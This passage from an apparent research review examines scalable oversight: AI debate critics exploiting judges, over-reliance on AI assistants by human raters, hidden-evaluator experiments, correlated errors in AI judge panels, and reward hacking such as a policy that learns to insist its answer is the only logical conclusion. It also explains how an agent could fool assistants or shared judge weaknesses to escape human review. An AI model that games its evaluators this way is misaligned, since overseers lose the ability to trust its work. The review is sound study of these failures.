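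Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, which rewarded the critic for every rejection and let it speak last. They suggest penalising critiques that the author can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would produce a sound procedure or only bring out subtler failures.

Wells and colleagues ran each setting only once. Kenton and colleagues object that the policy could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by restricting its private reasoning. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from a capable model learning to work within that restriction. Still, both teams saw the critic exploit the judge when its critiques had no effective limit. They used different models and problems, so the danger is probably general.

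### Whether judging improves with the work

Even a judge that is good enough today must improve as policies do. One finding suggests that skill at influence generalizes across tasks more easily than skill at the work. When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on true answers, it scored much higher on the training problems than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller when they trained it against a judge. Cutting the number of training problems to a fifth widened the gap sharply for true answers and only slightly for the judge. Their explanation is that a judge makes the same mistakes across many problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each. If they are right, $b$, the agent's skill at influence, can grow faster than $a$, its skill at the work, even when developers aren't trying to make it persuasive.

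Judges may be slower to improve on work that nobody can check against an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals written by an AI model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers made with strong confidence and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs.

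The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the strongest models at carrying out practical tasks.

The sample is too small to rank the models. With 92 pairs, a model that only guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from luck. But if the models' judgement of research had kept up with their practical work, the strongest should have come close to the researchers. None did, so on this evidence their judgement has lagged behind.

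The researchers' verdicts could be wrong, however, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another on an estimated 53% of pairs, and the filtering then selected the clear cases. Some of the gap may reflect different priorities. Baig and colleagues found signs that when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. On 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* could form a considered opinion, because the people had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models used little reasoning and had no web search.

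The test also didn't use proposals from a policy trained to appeal to the judge. Lyu and colleagues' more accurate judge was exploited more often, and Liu and colleagues found that a small judge's agreement with a stronger one did little to predict how well it would hold up in training. A model that reached 77% on this test could still be easy to influence.

If judging lags, how quickly does control slip away? Haosen Wang cites work by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which models successful oversight as a function of the capability gap between the two sides, using Elo ratings specific to each task. Elo ratings come from chess. If the agent's rating is $d$ points above the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

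$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

If an overseer is always one generation behind the agent and therefore starts out rated 100 points lower, its chance of success is 36%. That chance stays the same if both ratings rise equally with each generation. If the agent gains 50 points more than the overseer each time, the chance falls to 15% after four generations. If the overseer gains 50 points more, it rises to 64%. These numbers are only illustrative, but in any model of this form, being behind matters less in the long run than improving more slowly.

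### An experiment that would decide the matter

The existing experiments do not settle the central question because most of them changed the judge and kept the policy nearly the same. Both explanations predict that a better judge will be fooled less in that case, but their predictions differ when the policy improves.

| Change | Wrong answers accepted if the judge's ability is the limit | Wrong answers accepted if the judge's lead is the limit |
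|---|---|---|
| Better judge, same policy | Fewer | Fewer |
| Better policy, same judge | About the same | More |
| Both better by the same amount | Fewer | About the same |

A decisive experiment would train each of five or six generations of one model family as a policy against each of the others as judge, including judges far weaker than the policy. Haosen Wang's design had only two sizes of policy. The tasks would need true answers that neither policy nor judge could see, because a stronger judge can be deceived along with the weaker one. They would also need to get harder as the policies improved. Otherwise the tasks would be easy for later policies, cheating would gain them little, and their judges would seem harder to fool than they are.

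Training would have to run for a long time, because the stronger judge's ratings of Liu and colleagues' policies rose slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000 and then rose sharply, whereas most of Wang's runs ended by step 200. Each pairing should run with and without a critic, and each policy should also train on the true answers, to show how much it could have learned. Before training begins, the researchers should measure how well every model solves the problems and judges other models' solutions, which would directly answer the question about judging skill.

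The most important runs would pair each policy with the judge one generation older. If true accuracy keeps rising and false acceptances stay level, better judges can keep genuine work worthwhile. If false acceptances climb from one generation to the next even with a critic, the pessimists are right about AI judges, and developers will need to limit what a policy can gain from the judges' verdicts. Testing only on maths wouldn't settle the question, because judges may do worse where correctness is harder to define. Judging programs with deliberately hidden security flaws, or forecasts of experiments whose results are known but unpublished, would be closer to judging research proposals.

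## Whether AI assistance makes human raters better judges

Developers also rely on people to judge AI systems, and people need help as much as AI judges do. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted up to 70% of a trained policy's wrong answers. An AI assistant could show such evaluators what they miss, but it also makes mistakes, so its value depends on whether people catch them. When they do, the person and the assistant together judge better than either would alone. A person who adopts the assistant's mistakes adds little, and an agent that fools the assistant has usually fooled that person too. Researchers call it over-reliance when someone follows an assistant's wrong verdict but would have judged correctly without it.

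*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early assistant of this kind, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to point out bugs in programs. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors who worked alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and quibbles than CriticGPT's own. But the assisted reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so the contractors seem to have contributed mainly by deleting false alarms. Later studies separate the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong, which is the only way to detect over-reliance.

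### Sending uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most encouraging results in October 2025. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users and asked online workers whether each was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already supplied the correct labels. An AI fact-checker also judged each sentence. It split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it about 50 times on each sentence, using the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

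| Who judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging its uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

In the last two rows, people judged only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences, while the majority verdict of unaided people was right on 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people added about 30 correct verdicts, or 1.6% of the whole set. The gain is small because the AI was usually confident, and people couldn't improve on its verdicts where it was very confident.

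This arrangement works only if the AI is less confident on sentences where it is less accurate, and if people don't find those sentences just as hard. Both conditions held here, but Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably inflated it a little.

In the last row, people saw the web searches and quotations that the AI had found, but not its reasoning or its verdict. Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due to practice, because this round was open to people who had taken part before. When Jain and colleagues later tested more practised people without help, the arrangement reached 90.3%.

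### Why verdicts help and hurt

Jain and colleagues gave different parts of the AI's output to separate groups of about 70 people to find out which kind of help worked. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
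| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy. Jain and colleagues report that the drop from the unaided level was highly significant.

Raters who saw everything did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the harm cancelled most of the benefit. Quotations alone helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong. They were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

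The likely reason is that a rater who sees only quotations still has to decide whether they support the sentence. If the AI found the right pages but drew the wrong conclusion from them, the rater can draw a better one. A rater who also sees the reasoning has a finished argument to accept or reject, and an argument for a wrong verdict can be as fluent as one for a right verdict. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw only its verdict were less accurate than unaided raters, but not significantly so. The drop in accuracy was larger, and significant, when the verdict came with reasoning or a confidence figure.

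Laziness doesn't seem to explain this. In another test, Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were right. Unaided raters were then right on 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong, up from 61.4% without the bonus, so the money apparently made them try harder. Raters who were offered the same bonus but saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning still did much worse on those sentences. Every form of help also made raters spend longer on each sentence.

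One group saw two full arguments, one for each verdict. These raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than with no help. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. This test is weak evidence about the debates described earlier, because the two arguments couldn't respond to each other and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides.

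Expertise only partly protects raters from an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers planted these errors, so accuracy might not fall by the same amount with a real product.

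### When raters improve

In a later round, Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice at checking facts. Without help, individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain ones, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the uncertain sentences, significantly worse than with no help.

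This makes sense if the assistant stays the same while the raters get better. Someone who is right 74% of the time has more to lose by deferring to an assistant that is right 60% of the time. A practised rater can also find the relevant web pages without help. A better assistant might have been useful again, but a trial with beginners can overstate how much assistance will help a few months later.

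Practice raised accuracy on the uncertain sentences by about seven points, slightly more than quotations did for beginners. Some of that rise could come from weaker raters dropping out, and some raters had also done similar tasks for other teams. Even so, a principal who wants better human judges should probably consider training them before giving them an assistant.

### People and AI on safety tasks

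Fact-checking suits this approach unusually well, because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider set of 1,886 questions, including reading comprehension, science and the detection of deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, excluding one set that was too easy for it. Sending its uncertain cases to people raised the score to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

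Xu and colleagues also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers on questions where the AI was unsure. Raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance, but these raters did no worse than unaided ones on questions the AI got wrong. The result shows only that the assistance helped little where raters most needed it.

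The largest study had a less favourable result. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. For some items, people judged whether an AI system's message was deceptive; for others, they judged whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%.

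The committee alone was right on 12.7% of the items, and Sonnet alone on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of the items. So there was a lot to gain from combining them, far more than in Xu and colleagues' study, where people were much weaker than the AI.

Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions.

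But committees corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with candidate answers. On the items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with smaller questions. Where the AI was right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and by 11.5 points with smaller questions.

One item shows how this can happen. A user asked an AI system which of several statements about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and its answer assumed that the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. The correct verdict is that this reply was deceptive, and all three unaided raters said so. With help, raters saw a reason to call the reply truthful and a reason to suspect it, and two of the three called it truthful.

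This was typical of the deception items. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so its reasons probably persuaded them. The smaller questions were supposed to leave people more to do, but on one set about world cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

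These comparisons weren't randomised, as far as the records show. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study, and all the unaided ratings on the robot tasks came from just 11 people. A weaker group of assisted raters could explain a drop in overall accuracy, but couldn't easily explain why assisted raters did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, since weaker raters should do worse on both. Jain and colleagues divided one pool of workers among their conditions and found the same pattern with verdicts.

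A second problem is that Shi and colleagues sorted items by whether the AI was right when it worked alone, but on two of the eight sets it could search the web only when working alone. The advice that raters saw on those sets may therefore have been worse than the AI's own answers. This probably explains part of a 26-point drop in accuracy on factual questions with candidate answers.

Choosing between the person's answer and the AI's after both had answered didn't help on average. Shi and colleagues tried several rules for choosing across 260 combinations of dataset, model, assistance and confidence measure. Even with the rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below always using the better of the two sources. Among the exceptions, one rule for choosing between Sonnet and unaided committees gained about 0.9 points over Sonnet alone.

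Sonnet's stated confidence was too weak a guide to whether it was right. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rules also missed many corrections because the AI was confidently wrong. In 39 cases on unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time, so one of the rules ignored the committee's correct answer.

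### How accuracy can rise while corrections fall

Overall accuracy is a poor test of an assistant, as an example with 100 items shows. The AI alone is right on 63 and wrong on 37, which are rounded figures close to those for Gemini and the smaller questions.

| Committee | Right where the AI is right (of 63) | Right where the AI is wrong (of 37) | Total right | Perfect choice between committee and AI |
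|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 49 | 13 | 62 | 76 |
| With help | 57 | 8 | 65 | 71 |

With assistance, the committee gets 65 items right instead of 62, so a principal who measured only accuracy would keep the assistant. But the committee now corrects only 8 of the AI's errors, down from 13. The eight right answers it gains are all on items the AI already had right, so they add nothing for a principal who also has the AI's verdicts. Even a principal who always chose correctly between the committee and the AI would now get at most 71 items right, down from 76.

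The loss matters more if an agent is trying to influence the verdict. Suppose it finds a style of argument that fools the assistant but wouldn't sway an unaided person. In the example, an assisted committee is right on about 90% of items when the assistant is right and on about 22% when it is wrong. The assisted committee so loses about 0.7 correct verdicts for each further item on which the agent fools the assistant, and its lead of three over the unaided committee disappears after four or five. If the assistant is wrong on 50 items instead of 37, the assisted committee gets 56 right, while the unaided one still gets 62.

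The calculation assumes that raters keep trusting the assistant as it gets worse. They might become suspicious if someone told them how often they had been wrong, but in much real work nobody knows the right answer. The calculation also assumes that the agent's new style doesn't sway unaided people. If it does, both committees get worse.

In the effort model, raters' over-reliance on the assistant largely determines $m_2$, the weight of the channel that runs through it. The best assistants would raise $w$, the evaluator's response to the work, without requiring the rater to trust their conclusions.

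Sending people only the cases the AI is uncertain about gives the agent another way to exploit the evaluation. If the agent can make the AI confidently wrong about a case, no person sees it. A principal could also send people a random sample of the confident cases, though this would take more of the raters' time.

Over-reliance can also hide an assistant's errors from the people who test it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions significantly changed the labels people chose and made people more confident, but no faster. The model scored higher when graded against labels people had made with its help. Many of these excerpts had more than one defensible label, so the assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. But a developer who grades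 an assistant against the judgments of people who use it will tend to overrate the assistant.

### Which forms of help hold up

The form of AI assistance with the best support is showing raters evidence without a verdict. It helped beginners and did no measurable harm, but these results come from one task and one research group. A program checked that every quotation came word for word from a web page, so the assistant couldn't pass on invented quotations. It could still select unrepresentative ones, and an agent might learn to write claims for which misleading pages are easy to find.

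Sending human raters the cases the AI was unsure about worked in fact-checking, with both new and experienced raters. It should work elsewhere when the AI's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy, which a principal can check beforehand on cases with known answers. The AI's confidence has not been a reliable guide on deception tasks, where an agent has the most reason to make the AI confidently wrong.

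It is harder to argue that verdicts with reasons, candidate answers and pre-filled steps protect against influence, though they can be useful when nobody is trying to fool the assistant. Both of Shi and colleagues' methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about when to treat groups of people differently. But these committees had started out much less accurate than the AI, so much of the improvement may have come from copying it.

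People could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts reveal about their speakers, does this to keep the first judgement independent. Shi and colleagues suggest testing the method on cases where the AI is confidently wrong, but neither they nor Jain and colleagues have done so. Even if people revise their answers too readily afterwards, the principal would still have the originals.

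Neither study let an agent optimise against the assisted rater. Jain and colleagues used a fixed set of sentences, Shi and colleagues used a fixed set of items, and in both studies the AI's errors arose without anyone searching for them. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues described how to fill this gap by training policies on ratings made with and without assistance and comparing the policies' work. They considered the experiment too expensive, and warned that a critic could introduce consistent new biases that make the trained policy worse.

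Wen and colleagues' method of counting accepted wrong answers before and after training would suit such an experiment. One policy could train on ratings from unaided people, another on ratings from people who see evidence, and a third on ratings from people who see verdicts and reasons. The results so far suggest that the third policy would learn to exploit the assistant's errors. The second policy's behavior is much harder to predict, because it would have to mislead people through evidence they can read for themselves.

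## Whether several raters, or an unknown one, turn effort back to the work

A principal can also use more raters, or keep the agent from knowing whose verdict will count, without making any rater better at telling good work from bad. Both changes are meant to discourage evaluator-specific influence, which works on one evaluator and is wasted on the others, such as running errands for one supervisor.

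### Two supervisors, one of whom counts

The best evidence is a field experiment that de Janvry and colleagues ran in rural China. Two provincial governments employed 3,785 young graduates in 788 townships as clerks, teachers and nurses, on two-year contracts. Nearly all wanted a permanent post afterwards, and fewer than half got one. Each graduate took orders from two supervisors of equal rank, a party leader and an administrative leader. Only one of them evaluated the graduate for promotion, and under the usual system the graduate knew from the start which one.

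In September 2017 the researchers introduced a lottery to choose which of each graduate's two supervisors would be the evaluator. Two thirds of the graduates learned the result immediately. The rest learned only that the lottery would take place the following June, at the end of the evaluation cycle. The researchers didn't tell the supervisors.

When graduates knew which supervisor was the evaluator, he rated them 0.31 points (0.24 standard deviations) higher on a seven-point scale than the other supervisor did. He was chosen by lottery, so if graduates hadn't influenced him, the two supervisors should have given the same ratings on average. When graduates didn't know who the evaluator was, the gap disappeared. The table shows what else changed.

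| Measure | Change when graduates didn't know the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 |
| Evaluator's rating (1 to 7) | +0.05, not significant |
| Other supervisor's rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 |
| Monthly pay | +49 yuan (2.3%) |
| Monthly pay, nurses only | +116 yuan (6.2%), just short of significance |

The colleagues' ratings are the most useful measure. Colleagues worked beside the graduates but had no say in promotions, so graduates had little reason to try to win their favor. The rise of 0.22 points is about as large as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Pay is more objective but covers less of the job. Differences in pay came from bonuses for things like attendance and overtime, and the nurses' gain in pay was worth nearly six extra night shifts a month.

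The evaluator's own rating and the promotion rate hardly moved. A government that looked only at its official scores would have concluded that the change had no effect.

Graduates who knew who their evaluator was reported getting more of their tasks from him, and they were seven percentage points more likely to say that he had set their most important one. The evidence of flattery is less direct. Evaluators from a graduate's home county rated her 0.19 points higher than other evaluators did, but only if she knew who was evaluating her. An evaluator's fondness for people from home should not depend on whether she knew, so de Janvry and colleagues conclude that the ratings were higher because graduates found these evaluators easier to influence.

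About two thirds of the supervisors whose graduates knew the result said they hadn't known it themselves, and the gap in ratings was about as large among them. This suggests that the gap didn't arise because evaluators found out about their role and behaved differently.

A bigger worry is that 24.5% of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors moved to other posts. Dropout was about equally common in both groups. When De Janvry and colleagues calculated how far selective dropout could have shifted the results, the effect on colleagues' ratings stayed between 0.18 and 0.24 points, but the effect on pay could have been as small as 5 yuan, with a wide margin of error. The improvement in colleagues' ratings is therefore more certain than the rise in pay.

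### What the graduates stood to gain

De Janvry and colleagues explain these results with a model in which a graduate divides a fixed amount of time among three activities. Common work, $X$, is visible to both supervisors. Only supervisor $j$ sees or assigns the tasks $x_j$, and $u_j$ is time spent flattering him. If $s_j$ is the chance that his rating will count, the graduate maximises

$$\alpha X + s_1(x_1 + u_1) + s_2(x_2 + u_2) - \text{cost of effort}$$

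where $\alpha$ is the value a supervisor puts on an hour of common work, compared with an hour devoted to him alone. The cost of each activity rises faster and faster as the graduate does more of it.

A graduate who knows that supervisor 1 is the evaluator has $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0$. An hour spent on supervisor 1 earns its full return, and an hour spent on supervisor 2 earns nothing. If she doesn't know which supervisor is the evaluator, $s_1 = s_2 = 1/2$, and an hour spent on either earns half the full return. An hour of common work still earns $\alpha$, because both supervisors see it. In a numerical example from de Janvry and colleagues, with three units of time and $\alpha = 3$, hiding the evaluator's identity raises common work from 2.15 to 2.55 units and lowers flattery from 0.42 to 0.23.

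Hiding the evaluator's identity doesn't automatically turn effort back to common work. A graduate who wants to stay on equally good terms with whoever turns out to be the evaluator now has to court two people, which takes twice the effort. Suppose she used to spend four hours a week on one supervisor. If she now spends one hour on each, she has two more hours for common work. But if she believes that a single offended supervisor could end her career, she might spend three hours on each and have two hours fewer. De Janvry and colleagues show that hiding the evaluator helps only if agents are willing enough to replace influence with common work, as these graduates apparently were.

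De Janvry and colleagues warn that their model describes this particular system and that its predictions could fail in other organisations. They also make an exception for cases where one supervisor sees the work more clearly and the organisation can tell which one. The organisation may then do better to appoint that supervisor openly than to risk drawing the worse judge.

The experiment also lasted less than a year. With more time under the new system, graduates might learn to impress both supervisors at once, for instance by speaking up in meetings that both attend.

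### From two raters to many

When graduates did not know which supervisor's evaluation would count, they could gain less from a favour, though the supervisors judged no more skilfully. With $n$ equally likely evaluators, a favour that works on only one of them helps only if that evaluator is the one who counts, so it keeps $1/n$ of its expected return. Influence that works on all $n$ keeps its full return.

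The same holds if every rater gives a score and the principal takes the average, since each rater then has $1/n$ of the weight. An agent that cares only about its expected score has the same incentives under a lottery and an average. The lottery requires only one rating, but it makes the reward depend more on luck.

In the effort model, influence on a single evaluator with $m = 0.5$ took 20% of the agent's effort. With $n$ raters, the agent has $n$ separate channels, each with a weight of $m/n$. Effort follows the squares of the weights, so the total for all of them is proportional to $n(m/n)^2 = m^2/n$. Let $m_s$ be the weight of influence that works on everyone and $m_p$ the weight of influence that works on one rater. The share of effort that goes to the work is then

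$$x = \frac{1}{1 + m_s^2 + m_p^2/n}$$

In the middle column of the table, each kind of influence takes 10% of the effort when there is one rater.

| Number of raters | All influence is specific to one rater | Half and half | All influence works on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 89% | 84% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 87% | 80% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 80% |

In the middle column, adding a second rater achieves almost half of the total gain possible from extra raters. After the fifth, a principal would gain more from a rater with different weaknesses than from another with the same weaknesses.

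### What averaging leaves behind

Statisticians have a matching result for the errors in an average. Suppose each rater's score misses the true quality by a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two raters have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average of $n$ scores adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, then divides by $n^2$:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

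With $\sigma = 1$ and five raters, this is 0.36 if $\rho = 0.2$ and 0.68 if $\rho = 0.6$. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.20. More raters shrink only the second term, so the variance never falls below $\rho$ (with $\sigma = 1$). Another way to put this is that $n$ raters are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five raters are worth 2.8 if $\rho = 0.2$ and 1.5 if $\rho = 0.6$.

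This describes errors on whatever work happens to arrive, but an agent under pressure looks for work that the raters overrate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect the two. Suppose an AI system writes $K$ answers to a question and submits the one with the highest average score. If $v$ is the variance of the average's error, and the errors have no unusually long tails, the score of the submitted answer exceeds its true quality on average by at most

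$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

plus any error that is the same for every answer to that question. With one judge and 1,000 answers, the limit is 3.7. To reach the same limit against five judges, the system would need about 26,000 answers if $\rho = 0.6$, but more than 200 million if $\rho = 0.2$. By this measure independent errors are extremely valuable. However, the calculation assumes that the judges' errors behave in the same way however hard the system searches. A policy in training changes the kind of answer it writes, and may find a type of answer that all five judges overrate.

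### How independent AI judges are

Developers often build panels from different companies' models, hoping they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on existing tests. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would produce a match 33% of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so agreement a little above 33% is unsurprising. But more accurate models shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for each model's maker and, where they knew it, its underlying design.

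Later studies measured correlations directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The last figure in the table comes from the formula above.

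| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges made from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

In Kohli's main test, the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. The majority of a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

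Part of this may come from the answer key, which was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often read differently. If the models share a stricter idea of what counts as a contradiction, their answers are scored as shared errors. The answer key can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli found a similar correlation on a test with fixed answers.

The forecasting figure is harder to interpret because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is inevitable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, and how much the outcome surprises everyone varies from question to question.

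Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. In Hossain and colleagues' study, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 between models from Google alone. Adjusting for item difficulty barely changed the correlation on the main test. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one, however, was only 0.07.

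The stronger judges had fewer shared errors, although those made up a larger part of the errors that remained, so these results don't show that developers should prefer weaker judges. The three leading models were each right on about 92% of the pairs, and their majority vote was right on 93.3%. The majority vote of five small models was right on only 70.5%, even though the five were in theory equivalent to more independent judges. The reported accuracies and correlations imply that two of the leading models were both wrong on about 5% of the pairs, and two of the small ones on about 16%.

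On a second test, about the safety of answers, the three leading models were less accurate and just as correlated. Their majority vote was right on 68.0% of the pairs, slightly below their individual average of 71%.

An average correlation across the panel can also hide a weakness that only some judges share. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the correct verdict on pairs of answers where judges swayed by answer order already favoured the one marked as worse. As they reversed more verdicts, the panel's apparent worth rose from 3.4 independent judges to 6.0, while its majority decisions became less reliable. An agent that could win over the judges with the shared weakness would control many of the votes, and the average correlation would not reveal this.

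### Training against a panel

Developers tried panels in training before they had these measurements. A reward-model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models so that a policy can't succeed by exploiting only one. In 2023, Coste and colleagues used computer-generated preference labels and argued that ensembles effectively reduce reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used people's preferences instead and found several reward hacks that ensembles didn't prevent. Afrin and Shihab reported that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before learning from those preferences, but that all the members still shared some weaknesses.

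A more recent experiment had a similar result with language models as judges. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on grade-school maths. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a judge would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and insist that it was the only logical conclusion.

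Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges with different designs. This made the reward smoother, but the collapse still happened, because the policy found similar formulas that most of the judges accepted. All four judges were small, and one was the policy itself, judging its own work as it changed, so a stronger panel might have delayed the collapse.

A stricter rule is to reward an answer only if every judge accepts it. If three independent judges each accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, all three accept 73% of right answers and 12.5% of wrong ones. Correcting a wrong answer then raises its chance of acceptance by about 60 percentage points, compared with 40 under a single judge. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the gain stays at 40.

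Zhou measured how far real judges are from being independent. Two Qwen3 models and a Gemma model separately accepted 45%, 26% and 60% of a set of wrong programs. If their errors were independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong program about 7% of the time, but they did so 16.4% of the time. Requiring every judge to accept an answer gave even less protection against maths answers from policies that had trained on a judge's verdicts. Three judges from different model families unanimously accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers. Those policies hadn't trained against all three, so much of what they had learned from one judge also worked on the others.

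Shared errors can also reduce the reward for genuine work, even when nobody tricks the judges. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, two models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Strict AI judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve such answers that came up in training. After training with this panel, the two models refused 85% and 95% of the former-capital questions they could previously answer, even though those questions hadn't appeared in training. Models that trained with an answer key refused at most 2%.

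Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal errors they all share. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, their scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, so a developer needs an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the judges.

Some developers discard answers on which the judges disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tests this filter for rubric-based rewards, warns that it may remove a case in which one judge correctly spotted a safety problem the others missed. The filter also keeps every case in which all the judges are fooled.

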